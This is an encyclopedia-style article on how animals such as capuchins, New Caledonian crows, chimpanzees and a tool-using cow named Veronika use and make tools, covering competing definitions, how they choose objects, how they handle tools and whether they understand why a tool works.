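# Tool Use and Tool Making in Humans and Other Animals, and Whether AI Systems Are Tools

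## What counts as a tool, and what counts as making one

Tool use means using an external object to act on a target, or to gain or change information about it. The target may be another object, another organism or the user's own body. Tool making, also called tool manufacture, means changing or joining objects so that the result works better as a tool. Humans do both constantly. A small minority of other species use tools, and fewer still make them. Researchers study those species to learn about animal minds and the beginnings of human technology. People also now disagree about how the word "tool" applies to artificial intelligence, because AI systems that people use as tools can now operate tools themselves.

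The standard animal example is a chimpanzee fishing for termites. It pushes a long blade of grass into a termite nest, the termites bite the grass, and the chimpanzee pulls them out before they can let go. This involves a user (the chimpanzee), a tool (the grass) and a target (the termites). The philosophers Dani and Ramsey (2025), in *Tool Use Beyond Humans*, find this three-part relation in the classical definitions of tool use and in the main definition that succeeded them. The relation distinguishes tool use from the skilled handling of objects in general. A capuchin monkey hanging from a pole by its tail handles the pole skillfully, as a rock climber does a handhold, but neither uses the object to act on something else.

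Whether an object counts as a tool or as a tool's target depends on what the user is trying to do. *Revisiting the Definition of Animal Tool Use*, by the computer scientists St. Amant and Horton, compares a wasp that pounds the soil around its nest with a pebble and a chimpanzee that pounds a nut on the ground. The movements are alike, and both leave a flattened patch of earth. The wasp's goal is to pack the soil, so the pebble is a tool and the ground is its target. The chimpanzee wants to open the nut, so the nut is the target and there is no tool. An observer has to infer these goals, and much of the disagreement about definitions is over how much inference a definition should allow.

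### How the definition changed

In 1963 the primatologist K. R. L. Hall defined tool use as an animal's use of an object, or of another living organism, to gain an advantage. The object had to be external to the animal's "bodily equipment" and increase the range or efficiency of its movements. In 1971 Jane Goodall, writing as Jane van Lawick-Goodall, described a tool as an external object used as "a functional extension of mouth or beak, hand or claw" to reach an immediate goal. Her own best example fits the word "immediate" poorly, because chimpanzees sometimes collect or make their fishing tools and then walk half a mile before using them.

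John Alcock's 1972 definition was the strictest of the early ones. It required a tool to be inanimate, not produced by the user's body, and used to change the position or form of a separate object. Under this definition, a horse that scratches its own back with a stick is not using a tool. Read literally, the definition also excludes a dolphin that covers its snout with a living sponge while foraging on the seabed.

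In 1980 Benjamin Beck loosened the restriction on targets. Under his definition a tool could change a target's "condition" as well as its form or position, and the target could be another organism or the user itself. But he made the conditions on use stricter. The tool had to be unattached to its surroundings, and the user had to hold or carry it during or just before use and be responsible for orienting it properly. Robert Shumaker, Kristina Walkup and Beck revised the definition in 2011 to allow attached objects that the user can manipulate, and to require the user to hold and directly manipulate the tool during or before use. Dani and Ramsey describe the 2011 version as the main point of reference in the field. The catalogue of animal behaviour based on it, *Animal Tool Behavior*, has a newer edition (Shumaker, Walkup and Beck 2024) that covers studies through 2023.

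Researchers are still some way from agreeing on a definition of tool use. In *A Tool for Every Job*, Crain, Giray and Abramson (2013) broke ten prominent definitions into 19 criteria and found none that all ten shared. The most common criterion, the use of an external object, appeared in seven. They also reviewed 100 publications on tool use from 1887 to 2009 and found 18 different definitions; fewer than half of the publications clearly cited the one they used. This disagreement affects any claim that a species uses tools. Crain and colleagues question, for instance, the claims about the veined octopus, which carries discarded coconut husks and assembles them into a shelter, and the tuskfish, which uses a rock as an anvil. Researchers had described both as tool users without properly testing the behaviour against a stated definition.

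### Hard cases

A bird's nest is an external object that the bird builds with skill and that improves its life. Van Lawick-Goodall excluded nest building from tool use because the beak or claw acts directly on the material. Shumaker and his co-authors put nests in a separate class, "construction", which they define as two or more objects physically linked into a functional, semi-permanent thing that the animal does not hold or manipulate as a whole once it is finished.

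A rat that presses a lever for food comes closer to using a tool. Some classical definitions count this as tool use, since the lever is external to the rat and gains it an advantage. Beck excluded it because the lever is fixed to the box. St. Amant and Horton showed the weakness of that reasoning with an invented case. A string with a hook on its free end hangs inside a tube from an anchor at the rim, and a bird swings the hook to catch the handle of a small bucket of food. The string is as firmly attached as the lever, yet most people would call this tool use. They argued that the test should be how much control the user has over the object, and that being unattached is only a rough sign of control. The 2011 wording includes "manipulable attached" objects, so it can cover the bird's string. It still excludes the lever because the rat neither holds nor orients it.

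Macaques sometimes grab an infant and hold it when an aggressive member of the group charges, which prevents or softens the attack. Under the 2011 definition the infant is a tool, in effect a shield, because any external object that the user can manipulate qualifies, alive or dead. Under Alcock's definition it would not be a tool. St. Amant and Horton count it as tool use when a macaque brandishes an infant at an aggressor as if it were an inanimate object, but they exclude most of what other researchers call social tool use, where one animal acts on a second to influence a third. That limit seems sensible, because without one like it every alliance in a monkey troop would count as a tool.

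The rifle is the most awkward of these cases. Shumaker and his co-authors class hunting with a spear or a bow as tool use, but hunting with a rifle as construction, like nest building. Their reason is that the shooter is not responsible for all the connections between rifle, bullet and animal, and never directly manipulates the bullet. Dani and Ramsey reply, convincingly, that shooting is much closer to spearing than to nest building. Requiring direct manipulation works well for sticks and stones but badly for any device whose internal mechanism does part of the job, including AI systems.

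Other doubts concern the word "condition". A chimpanzee that puts on a researcher's hat changes its own condition, but few people would call that tool use. St. Amant and Horton proposed replacing changes of condition with two kinds of goal. The user either alters a target through a dynamic mechanical interaction, such as striking or probing, or mediates the flow of information between itself and its surroundings or other organisms. The hat only rests on the chimpanzee's head, so wearing it meets neither goal.

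Their second clause covers the first reported tool use by a wild gorilla, which used a stick to test the depth of the water it was wading through. The gorilla was using the stick to get information, not to alter anything. Shumaker and his co-authors considered adding a sentence specifying that an organism's "condition" may include its sensory input or knowledge, but decided that the definition didn't need it. St. Amant has since written on the Oxford University Press blog that their definition supersedes his, though his wording is clearer on this point.

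### Tooling, and the case for keeping the wider category

Dorothy Fragaszy and Madhur Mangalam argued in 2018 that refining the concept of tool use would not make it useful. They said the category, which covers wasps, archerfish and apes, is so mixed that membership predicts almost nothing about an animal's psychology or ecology. Reports of tool use in other species, they wrote, "provoke curiosity, but rarely contribute to theoretical advances". They proposed replacing tool use with a narrower concept, tooling. An animal is tooling when it grasps an object, so that body and object become a single system, and then uses that system to manage the spatial relation between the object and a target, deliberately producing a mechanical effect. Researchers can measure the movements involved, count the spatial relations the animal has to manage and compare the results across species.

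The definition of tooling excludes many behaviours. Throwing and dropping don't count because the object leaves the animal's grasp before it has its effect. Baiting doesn't count either, because crocodilians that balance small sticks on their snouts to lure birds never grasp the sticks. Dani and Ramsey point out that some of the excluded behaviours were founding examples of the field. Hall took primates breaking off branches and throwing them at intruders as a standard of what tool use means, and van Lawick-Goodall did the same with birds that drop stones on hard-shelled food. The definition also separates behaviours that seem alike. A hyacinth macaw that wedges a piece of wood or leaf around a nut in its beak to make cracking easier is tooling, but a ground squirrel that applies shed snakeskin to its fur to repel predators is not, although both animals solve a problem by applying one thing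 to another.

Dani and Ramsey keep the wide category and divide it in two ways. The user may keep hold of the object throughout or release it, and the object may work by mechanical contact or by changing the flow of information. The combinations give four kinds of tool use:

| | Mechanical effect | Informational effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Object kept** | A New Caledonian crow uses a twig to extract prey from a crevice | A gorilla tests the depth of water with a stick |
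| **Object released** | An Egyptian vulture launches a rock at an egg | A California ground squirrel throws material to keep a snake from finding its burrow |

Tooling is in the top left cell. The gorilla comes very close to tooling because it grips the stick, feels through the tip, and presses it against the bed of the water. It belongs in a different cell because the purpose of the contact is to learn something, not to change the bed. Dani and Ramsey add that the observation is isolated and anecdotal, so the example is more useful for illustrating the category than for supporting any claim about gorillas.

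Their scheme resolves the complaint about exclusions, and it lets researchers extend the measurements developed for tooling to cases such as the flight of thrown stones. It is less clear whether it resolves the complaint about prediction. Dani and Ramsey expect generalisations to hold better within each cell than across tool use as a whole, but this has not yet been shown. The released and mechanical cell contains both the vulture and the archerfish, which spits at insects to knock them into the water. St. Amant and Horton doubt whether a jet of water is enough of an object to count as a tool.

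### Found objects and made tools

An object that an animal uses without altering it is a found object, and one that it has altered to work better is a made tool. There are four basic ways to alter an object. Detaching means breaking the object away from whatever holds it, as a gorilla does when it tears up a sapling to brandish at an intruder. Removing material means taking away parts that are useless or in the way, such as the side leaves on a stem. Joining means connecting separate objects, as a person does when fixing a stone point to a wooden shaft. Reshaping means changing the object's form without adding or removing anything, as in bending a straight wire into a hook. Making one tool may require several of these. For example, New Caledonian crows make some of their probes by detaching a strip from a barbed *Pandanus* leaf and shaping it by removing material.

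The difference between a found object and a made tool lies in the object's history and may not be visible in its form. If an animal snaps a stick off a branch to use it, the stick is a made tool, if only barely, while an identical stick from the forest floor is a found object. Someone who first sees the animal with the stick already in its mouth cannot tell which it is.

Making a tool does not always involve using one. St. Amant and Horton discuss a chimpanzee that throws a stone against a hard surface to knock off flakes. The chimpanzee is making a tool, but during the throw the stone is the target of the action and is not yet a tool. Researchers disagree about how to classify arranging objects. Some chimpanzees wedge one stone under another that serves as an anvil, lay a nut on the anvil and strike the nut with a third stone. The primatologist Tetsuro Matsuzawa counts the wedge as a tool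 acting on another tool, while St. Amant and Horton class the wedging as preparation, like a carpenter clamping down a board before sanding it.

### Which animals use tools

Tool use is rare, but it occurs in many kinds of animals. Biro, Haslam and Rutz (2013), in *Tool use as adaptation*, report it in four phyla and nine classes: sea urchins, insects, spiders, crabs, snails, octopuses, fish, birds and mammals. It has evolved independently more than once within several of these classes, perhaps dozens of times. Yet the documented cases come from less than 1% of known animal genera, and from an even smaller share of species. Tool use seems rarer under water than on land, possibly because water slows blows, streamlined bodies are poor at gripping things, and divers see only a fraction of what animals do there.

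Digger wasps close their burrows with stones. Antlions, insect larvae that hunt from pits, throw sand at their prey. A blanket octopus, in an example from the magazine Sapiens, carries venomous jellyfish tendrils along its arms for protection. Biro and colleagues' list of animals that routinely use tools to get food in the wild includes chimpanzees, orangutans, capuchins, long-tailed macaques, bottlenose dolphins, sea otters, woodpecker finches, New Caledonian crows and green-backed herons. The list of tool users keeps growing. *Island of the tool users* (Cooperrider, 2026), a podcast interview with the cognitive biologist Alice Auersperg, discusses her recent study of flexible tool use by a cow named Veronika. *Why Don't All Animals Use Tools?* (Haslam and Desmond, 2026) reports that researchers still cannot predict when, why and in which animals tool use will arise.

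Musgrave and Sanz (2019) note in *Animal Tool Use* that tool making and flexible tool use are both rarer than tool use in general. The known makers include chimpanzees, New Caledonian crows and, in captivity, Goffin's cockatoos. Animals without a reputation for cleverness also make tools. For example, a cricket in southern India carves a hole in a leaf and uses the leaf to amplify his song.

### Stereotyped use, flexible use and intelligence

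Researchers have long distinguished stereotyped from flexible tool use. Stereotyped use is a fixed routine that a whole species shares, with little variation between individuals. It appears in only one context and develops the same way even in animals reared alone. Flexible use varies with the problem and the individual. The survey *Robot tool use* (2023) illustrates the contrast with antlions, which throw sand the same way in every setting, and chimpanzees, which adjust their sticks carefully even within a single bout of termite fishing. Hall thought the two had very little in common and shared a name only because both superficially resembled human behaviour.

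More recent work treats flexible and stereotyped tool use as the ends of a range. *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between* (Colbourne and Auersperg, 2025) argues that the strict division has held back comparisons between species. New Caledonian crows, for example, develop basic stick use without ever seeing an adult do it, which suggests instinct, but they also take account of a tool's length and diameter and can use several tools in sequence.

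The definitions of tool use don't require intelligence. Researchers deliberately left mental processes out of them to avoid reading human thought into animal behaviour, and an animal can meet every condition with an inherited routine. Early observers were less careful. Colbourne and Auersperg recall that C. Lloyd Morgan, a founder of comparative psychology, described the digger wasp's pounding as intelligent behaviour of a kind that some would call rational. Seed and Byrne (2010), in *Animal tool-use*, mention the complaint that the fascination with tools is arbitrary, since activities such as nest building can be just as complex without demanding much thought. But they defend studying tool use as a way to find out what an animal knows about the tool and whether it anticipated needing one.

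Some woodpecker finches in the Galápagos use tools and others do not, depending on population, habitat and food supply. Dani and Ramsey describe a 2011 experiment in which Irmgard Teschke and colleagues gave four problems to tool-using woodpecker finches, to woodpecker finches that did not use tools, and to a related species of tree finch that never uses tools. The researchers expected the tool users to learn faster because the tasks resembled their natural way of foraging. But the tool users did no better on the problems about physical objects, and did better on only one general learning task.

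However, bird species that use tools have larger brains on average than those that do not, and among primates tool use is correlated with innovation and social learning. These correlations across many species do not show what a particular animal understands about the tool it uses. The evidence from finches suggests that it may understand no more than its neighbours that do not use tools.

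## Choosing a found object and handling it

Most objects around an animal are useless for any particular job. A stick may be too short to reach the food, a stone may crumble at the first blow, and a stem may be too stiff to follow a winding tunnel. Psychologists use the word affordance for an action that an object makes possible for a particular user, such as reaching or pounding. A one-kilogram stone affords pounding to a capuchin monkey strong enough to lift it, but not to a crow. An animal that uses found objects has to choose ones that afford the right action, and then control something that is not part of its body.

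### Weight

The energy of a falling stone equals its mass times the acceleration due to gravity (about 9.8 metres per second squared) times the height of the drop. A 1 kg stone that drops 0.5 m delivers about 4.9 joules. A 0.25 kg stone delivers about 1.2 joules from the same height and would have to fall 2 m to match the heavier stone. Striking four times as often may not make up the difference, because a weak blow may not damage the shell at all. Visalberghi, Addessi and colleagues (2009), in *Selection of Effective Stone Tools by Wild Bearded Capuchin Monkeys*, note that quartzite stones lighter than 150 to 200 g are too light to crack palm nuts, even for an adult human.

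Real capuchin blows are close to the heavier of these two examples. In *Kinematics and Energetics of Nut-Cracking in Wild Capuchin Monkeys*, Liu, Simpson and colleagues (2009) measured four monkeys in Brazil that raised stones of 1.32 and 1.46 kg to an average height of 0.33 m. In free fall, those stones would deliver 4.3 and 4.7 joules. The two males also added energy on the way down, so their blows were harder. The stones weighed between 33 and 77% of the monkeys' body weight, so every lift takes a lot of effort and a monkey has good reason to choose its stone carefully.

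Bigger stones are usually heavier, so a monkey that always took the bigger one would do well without attending to weight at all. Visalberghi and colleagues tested for this with artificial stones whose size was no guide to their weight. Their subjects were eight wild capuchins that routinely cracked nuts at Boa Vista, in the Brazilian state of Piauí. The researchers cleared the area of other hammers, gave a monkey a nut, and let it choose between two or three stones, only one of which was suitable. Most monkeys had ten trials with each kind of choice. Adding up the results for the individual monkeys gives these totals:

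| Stones on offer | Suitable stone touched first | Suitable stone carried to the anvil |
|---|---|---|
| Crumbly sandstone or hard siltstone | 78 of 80 trials | 79 of 80 |
| Small or large natural quartzite | 71 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Same size, one heavier | 47 of 76 | 65 of 76 |
| Small and heavy, or large and light | 62 of 77 | 77 of 77 |
| Large and heavy, large and light, or small and light | 21 of 64 | 64 of 64 |

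With natural stones, the monkeys could see which one to take and usually went straight to it. With three stones, two of them artificial, they touched the right one first only a third of the time, as expected by chance, but they carried the heavy stone every time. Before carrying one, they found out which was heavy by moving and lifting the stones, and some monkeys also tapped them with their fingernails, as capuchins do to check whether a nut is full. They tapped in 12% of trials with the same-size stones, 26% with the misleading pair and 48% with the three stones, but never when all the stones were natural.

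All eight monkeys carried the small, heavy stone on their first trial with the misleading pair, so they had not learned to choose it from earlier trials with that pair. The results were slightly less uniform when the stones were the same size, with one monkey, Jatobá, carrying the heavier stone in only five of ten trials.

These differences were easy to feel, since the heavy stone weighed 4 to 18 times as much as the light one. Fragaszy, Greenberg and colleagues (2010), in *How wild bearded capuchin monkeys select stones and nuts*, made the choice harder. They gave ten monkeys at the same site a choice between two manufactured stones of the same shape and volume, with weight ratios of roughly 2:1, 1.8:1 or 1.35:1. The monkeys took the heavier stone in 362 of 466 trials, or 78%. Their preference was weaker at the closest ratio, and also when they had an easily cracked nut, even though the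 stones in those trials differed by 2:1. The monkeys could detect a difference of that size, so they probably cared less about weight when a lighter stone would do.

Fragaszy and colleagues then asked ten blindfolded people to find the heavier of two stones without lifting them, using the monkeys' methods. They were right 73% of the time. They averaged 8.4 correct choices out of 10 when they pushed or rolled the stones, but only 6.1 when they tapped them. Tapping therefore seems a poor way to judge weight, at least for people, and the monkeys may have learned more from moving the stones.

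In *Wild bearded capuchin (Sapajus libidinosus) select hammer tools*, Massaro, Liu and colleagues (2012) found that capuchins take account of both a stone's mass and its distance from the anvil. A heavier stone is not always better, because the monkey may have to carry it to the nut. Chimpanzees also select by weight. In *Do Chimpanzees Use Weight to Select Hammer Tools?*, they preferred the heavier of several hammers that looked identical, and the best performer, Loi, had cracked nuts before.

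### Length, thickness and hooks

New Caledonian crows use sticks to get insect larvae out of holes, so a stick's length and thickness matter more to them than its weight. In 2002 Jackie Chappell and Alex Kacelnik put food at different distances inside a transparent pipe and offered two captive crows sticks of various lengths. Both birds chose a stick that matched the distance more often than expected by chance. In a 2004 study of diameter, their crows preferred the thinnest of three usable sticks. A thin stick fits almost any hole, so the crows could make this choice without comparing the stick with the hole. *New Caledonian crows attend to multiple functional properties of complex tools* (St Clair and Rutz, 2013) concludes from such studies that at least some crows can select a suitable straight stick without trial and error.

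A hooked stick is harder to use because it only works one way round. St Clair and Rutz tested whether crows attend to the hook with eight wild-caught birds that had all made hooked tools during a preliminary test. They gave each bird replica tools, either lying flat or standing in a shallow hole with the hook up or down, and put meat in a hole about a metre away. Every bird put the hooked end in first, at the first attempt, however the tool had been presented. (One bird dropped out of two of the three tests because it broke the hooks off.)

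On the crows' own tools, the hooked end is also more curved and has a patch of stripped bark, so crows could use any of these features to tell the ends apart. In a further experiment, St Clair and Rutz made tools with two of these features at opposite ends. All eight birds inserted the hooked end rather than the stripped end. They also favoured the hook over the curve, by six birds to one on one kind of tool and seven to one on another, though neither result was statistically significant on its own. When there was no hook, all eight inserted the curved end. The birds often picked a tool up the wrong way round and corrected it before use. With the hook at one end and stripped bark at the other, for example, only three of the eight had the hook in their preferred working position at pick-up, but all eight did by the time they carried the tool to the food.

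Crows pay much less attention to some other tools. Their barbed *Pandanus* strips, for example, catch prey only if the barbs point the right way. When researchers in an earlier experiment presented wide strips upside down, the crows generally used them that way and failed. Some birds eventually turned the strips over, but they also did this when a correctly held strip wasn't working, and even when the strip had no barbs. They seem to have been following a rule such as "if this fails, turn it round", which requires no attention to barbs. One captive crow also chose at random between a straight and a hooked wire for lifting a bucket, although she preferred to hold the hooked wire the right way round. The crows' good results with hooked sticks may therefore depend on experience with that kind of tool.

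### Stiffness

A probe for termite fishing has to bend because the tunnels in a termite mound twist. A stiff probe is likely to jam or puncture a wall, while a flexible one can follow the bends and give more termites a chance to bite. A rod's resistance to bending is called its flexural rigidity, *EI*, where *E* is the stiffness of the material and *I* depends on the size and shape of the rod's cross-section. For a round rod, *I* increases with the fourth power of the radius, so a twig twice as thick as another of the same wood is 16 times as rigid. A chimpanzee can get a flexible probe by choosing a thin stem or a soft material.

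Pascual-Garrido, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) measured the rigidity of plants available to the chimpanzees of Gombe, Tanzania, in *Engineering skills in the manufacture of tools by wild chimpanzees*. They took 544 samples from 194 plants of 26 species growing within 20 m of termite mounds that the chimpanzees fished. Each sample was within the size range of real probes and came from material that a person could detach with hands or fingernails. The researchers bent each sample in a portable testing machine within three hours of cutting it and calculated its rigidity from how it bent.

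Samples from species that the chimpanzees use were 51% less rigid than samples from species they never use. The never-used species were 175% more rigid than the most preferred ones. Within the species that chimpanzees use, plants with scars from previous tool-taking also gave more flexible samples than plants without scars. Differences in thickness do not explain these results, because the analysis controlled for the size and shape of each sample.

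So the chimpanzees' choices make mechanical sense, but it is less clear that they choose plants for their flexibility. Pascual-Garrido and colleagues did not test whether flexible probes catch more termites, and they measured samples they had cut themselves because they could not collect the chimpanzees' own tools fresh. They suggest that some plants might also be quicker to find or to turn into a probe. Young chimpanzees learn termite fishing largely by watching their mothers, so they could end up with a good plant by copying their mothers' choices. Chimpanzees at Fongoli and Mt. Assirik in Senegal, more than 5,000 km away, use plants from one of the same genera, *Grewia*. This fits the mechanical explanation, because they can't have copied the Gombe chimpanzees.

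### Veronika and the deck brush

Veronika, the cow mentioned earlier, is a Swiss Brown who lives as a family pet in the Austrian village of Nötsch. She was 13 when Alice Auersperg and Antonio Osuna-Mascaró published their study of her in January 2026. Her owner, Witgar Wiegele, had seen her pick up sticks and scratch herself with them, clumsily at first, since she was about three. He kept her supplied with sticks and later rakes, so she had roughly ten years of practice before the experiment.

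Osuna-Mascaró put a deck brush, a stiff broom with a long handle, on the ground in front of the cow. He randomised whether the bristles pointed left or right, according to *Flexible use of a multi-purpose tool by a cow*, an account from the researchers' own university, Vetmeduni. He then recorded which end she used and where she scratched. *We Didn't Even Think About Looking* (Leslie, 2026) reports 70 trials in seven sessions.

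Veronika used the bristled end about 2.5 times as often as the handle, Osuna-Mascaró told the German broadcaster in DW's *Meet Veronika, the clever cow with tools to scratch herself* (2026). He first took her use of the handle for a mistake, but then noticed a pattern:

| End of the brush | Where she used it | How she moved it |
|---|---|---|
| Bristles | Tough skin on the upper body, including the back and rump | Long, broad strokes |
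| Handle | Soft skin underneath, including the udder, belly and navel flap | Careful, gentle pushes |

Scientific American's *A tool-using cow is challenging what we know about farm animal intelligence* reports that all of this scratching was on the rear half of her body, which is otherwise hard for her to reach. She lifted the brush with her tongue and clamped it with her teeth. She couldn't adjust it after that, so she had to choose which end to use before she started scratching. Because the brush lay in a random direction each time, she could not have produced the pattern just by always taking the end on one side.

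Using different parts of one object for different purposes is called multipurpose tool use. Before Veronika, researchers had consistently documented it only in humans and chimpanzees. She may have used the handle on her belly because the bristles hurt there, or because a bare stick was easier to steer underneath her. The experiment can't fully separate these explanations, because a cow's tough skin is mostly on top and its tender skin underneath. Veronika could have learned either preference over years of scratching, by repeating what felt good.

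The other limit is that Veronika is only one cow. In Science Media Centre Spain's *It is demonstrated for the first time that a cow can use tools* (2026), animal behaviour researcher Christian Nawroth says that a single subject can show that the capacity exists but not how common it is. Miquel Llorente, a psychologist at the University of Girona, agrees and adds that Veronika's history matters, since few cattle live so long or have so many objects and people around them. Online videos show other cattle behaving similarly, including Brahman bulls, whose lineage may have separated from Veronika's about two million years ago. But Auersperg and Osuna-Mascaró stress that a few individuals using tools do not make cattle a tool-using species.

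According to the magazine Nautilus, Veronika's behaviour counts as "egocentric" tooling, meaning she directs the tool at herself. Researchers consider this simpler than allocentric tooling, in which the target is a separate object. Veronika has less to keep track of because her target is part of her own body, so it is always in the same place relative to her. She can also feel through her skin where the brush is and whether it is working. A crow that rakes in a pellet of food has to watch both the pellet and the end of the stick, and the pellet may roll away when the stick touches it.

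### Controlling an object once it is held

Holding a tool changes the mechanics of movement. A grasped stick adds at least one degree of freedom, which is an independent way to move, such as bending at the elbow. The stick can sit at different angles in the grip, so the user has to keep its angle steady or allow for it. Grasping the stick also shifts the point of action, where the movement has its effect, from the hand or beak to the tip of the tool. The user has no skin or muscles at the tip and has to control it from the other end.

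A small error in how an animal grips a stick can put the tip well off target. If a crow holds a 13 cm stick by one end, at 17 degrees to the line of its beak, the tip will be about 3.8 cm to the side of where the beak is pointing. With an error of 0.6 degrees, the tip will be off by little more than a millimetre.

The target can also change during the task. A palm nut weakens as it cracks, so a blow that was suitable a moment ago may now smash the kernel. Mangalam and Fragaszy, in *Wild Bearded Capuchin Monkeys Crack Nuts Dexterously*, found that capuchins strike repeatedly with moderate force and adjust each strike to the nut's condition after the previous one.

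In *Learned precision tool use in carrion crows*, Moll, Würzler and Nieder (2025) tracked how this kind of control develops. Carrion crows do not habitually use tools in the wild, and the three birds in the study had never used one. Each had to take a 13 cm stick from a dispenser and rake a food pellet out of a flat transparent box. The pellet lay at the left, middle or right of the far end, beyond the beak's reach. If the crow pulled too hard, the pellet could fall off the table and be lost.

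A trainer taught the birds the task step by step over 22 to 28 sessions. The birds then practised alone while two cameras filmed them at 200 frames a second, and software tracked the stick, the beak and the pellet. The analysis covered 9,164 trials over 19 to 25 sessions per bird.

At first, the crows swept the pellet back and forth with large, inaccurate movements. With practice, they moved the stick tip along a more consistent path, took less time and lost fewer pellets. They also developed individual styles. Two always slid the pellet out on the right. When the pellet started at the left or right, the third bird slid it out on that side. This bird had practised with only those two positions for 15 sessions, and its movements were already consistent when the pellet appeared in the middle again.

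The crows adjusted their movements as they worked, rather than just repeating a few they had memorised. Sometimes the stick slipped past the pellet, and finishing the usual stroke would have left the food behind. The birds then slowed the stick, reversed it and got it behind the pellet again. In 811 trials with a single slip, the median time between losing and regaining control ranged from 183 to 395 milliseconds, depending on the bird and the pellet's position. When the feeder failed to deliver a pellet, the crows usually put the stick back without inserting it in the box.

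They also corrected the angle of their grip. After pulling out the stick, a crow often tossed it slightly and caught it again in better alignment. In the largest set of trials with a single toss, one crow reduced the median error from 17.0 to 0.6 degrees, the figures in the example above. If one toss was not enough, the same bird typically tossed the stick again about 155 milliseconds later. Veronika could not correct her grip this way with the brush clamped in her jaws.

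Moll and colleagues conclude that trial and error can produce tool handling comparable to that of New Caledonian crows, without any special adaptation for tools. However, Sugasawa (2025), in *Stick dexterity in carrion crows*, points out that the flat box made the task easier than the vertical holes in which researchers usually test crows. The carrion crows also never pressed the stick against a surface to adjust their grip, the most common method in New Caledonian crows, but three birds are too few to tell whether the species differ in this. The birds were also not new to sticks in general, since carrion crows build their nests with them.

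### How the nervous system represents a held tool

People who use a tool skilfully often feel that they are acting directly with its tip. In 1996 Atsushi Iriki, Michio Tanaka and Yoshiaki Iwamura reported a possible neural basis for this feeling. They trained macaques to pull in food with a rake and recorded from neurons in the parietal cortex, which receives signals from both touch and vision. Some of these neurons responded both to touch on the monkey's hand and to the sight of objects near it. After the monkey had used the rake for a few minutes, these neurons also responded to objects seen anywhere along the rake. Other neurons, which responded to touch around the shoulder, began to respond to objects seen anywhere the monkey could reach with the rake. The change did not occur when the monkey held the rake without using it.

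Iriki and his colleagues interpreted this as a change in the body schema, the brain's working model of the body's position and extent. In their view, the model now included the rake, as if the arm had grown. Moll and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in crows, with neurons tracking the tip of the stick during tool use and the tip of the beak at other times. They did not record from the crows' brains, so this is a hypothesis for later experiments to test.

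Nicholas Holmes and Charles Spence proposed a simpler explanation, that using a rake changes what the monkey attends to. The food will arrive at the far end of the rake, so the monkey watches that end and prepares to act there. This could make the neurons respond more strongly to objects near that end without any change in the body schema. It would also explain why holding the rake passively had no effect, since a monkey that isn't using the rake has no reason to attend to its tip.

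The two accounts make different predictions about the middle of a tool. If the body schema stretches along a tool, it should include the shaft, but a user attending to the working end has no reason to attend to the shaft. In 2004 Holmes, Gemma Calvert and Spence tested this by having people hold tools and judge vibrations at their hands while lights flashed at different points along the tools. Lights near the two ends of a tool affected the judgements more than lights near the middle. This favours the attention account, but not decisively. When Holmes re-analysed seven experiments of this type in 2012, he again found no support for a literal extension of the space around the hand. But the effects were small and the experiments had little statistical power, and he questioned whether the method could settle the matter.

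In *Sensing with tools extends somatosensory processing beyond the body* (2018), Luke Miller and colleagues asked people to hold a wooden rod and judge by touch, without seeing it, where along its length an object had made contact. People did this accurately, although they could directly feel only the part of the rod in their hand.

The information comes from the rod's vibrations. A rod has several natural patterns of vibration, and a tap excites each pattern strongly at points that move a lot in it and hardly at all at points that stay still. Each location therefore produces its own mixture of vibrations, which travels along the rod to the hand. Miller and colleagues measured these mixtures and fed them into a computer model of the touch receptors in the skin. The timing of the simulated nerve signals was enough to identify where the contact occurred, and the model predicted the judgements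 people had made.

Attention alone cannot tell a person where something has hit a rod. The nervous system has to extract the location from the rod's vibrations. Miller and colleagues conclude that the nervous system treats a tool as a sensory extension of the body. But their experiments do not show that Iriki's interpretation of the macaque neurons was correct, since a person could learn to interpret a rod's vibrations without the brain representing the rod as part of the arm.

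## Whether users understand why a tool works

An animal can use a tool well without knowing why it works. A monkey that reliably pushes food out of a tube and keeps it away from a hole may expect unsupported food to fall. But it may only have learned to associate an action with its usual result, or it may follow a simple rule such as "push from the end farther from the food". Because all three produce the same behaviour in the original task, researchers change the task so that an animal relying on the association or the rule would fail.

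### Insight

The German psychologist Wolfgang Köhler studied chimpanzees on Tenerife during the First World War. He hung fruit out of reach and left boxes and sticks nearby. Some chimpanzees jumped for the fruit, gave up, and later went straight to a box, moved it under the fruit and climbed up. Köhler attributed such solutions to insight, a sudden grasp of how the parts of a problem fit together. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike, by contrast, had found that cats only gradually got faster at escaping from puzzle boxes.

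A sudden solution can depend on earlier learning. In 1945 Herbert Birch asked six young chimpanzees to rake in food with a stick, and only two managed it. After three days of playing with sticks, all six did it quickly. In 1984 Robert Epstein and colleagues trained pigeons to push a box towards a target and, separately, to climb on a box and peck a toy banana. When the banana hung out of reach and the box stood elsewhere, the pigeons hesitated, then combined the two trained habits in a way that looked like insight, pushing the box under the banana and climbing up.

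New Caledonian crows have also produced sudden solutions. In a 2009 experiment, crows learned to trigger a platform by pushing it with their beaks. When the researchers moved the platform out of reach, the birds dropped stones on it. According to Taylor (2020), in *Folk Physics for Crows?*, the crows may have understood that the platform needed a certain force, or only that something had to touch it. In a later experiment, researchers offered crows heavy objects of one colour, which could trigger the platform, and light objects of another colour, which could not. None of the crows that solved the task preferred the heavy objects, so they seem to have understood that something had to touch the platform but not that it needed a certain force.

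### The trap tube

The most widely used test of causal understanding in tool users is the trap tube, a transparent horizontal tube with a hole in the middle and a small container, the trap, below it. Food lies to one side of the hole. If the animal inserts a stick at the end farther from the food, the stick passes over the hole and pushes the food out. If the animal inserts it at the nearer end, the stick pushes the food into the trap.

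In *Lack of comprehension of cause-effect relations in tool-using capuchin monkeys* (1994), Visalberghi and Limongelli gave this trap-tube task to four capuchins that could already push food out of a plain tube. Three were still at chance after 140 trials. The fourth, Rb, succeeded in 95% of her last 60 trials. The researchers then moved the trap off centre, so that pushing from the end farther from the food sent the food into the trap. Rb had learned a rule based on distance, so she kept pushing from the far end and got the food in only 20% of trials.

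*Comprehension of cause-effect relations in a tool-using task by chimpanzees* (Limongelli, Boysen and Visalberghi, 1995) reports slightly better results. Two of the five chimpanzees solved the original task and also did well with the off-centre trap, so they weren't just following Rb's rule. But both made errors early in the new test, so they may have quickly learned a second rule.

In another control, experimenters turn the tube upside down. The trap is now above the food and cannot catch it, so an animal that understands the trap has no reason to avoid it. Megan, the only successful chimpanzee in a study by psychologist Daniel Povinelli's group, still inserted the stick at the end farther from the food in 39 of 40 trials. Povinelli concluded that she did not understand how the trap worked.

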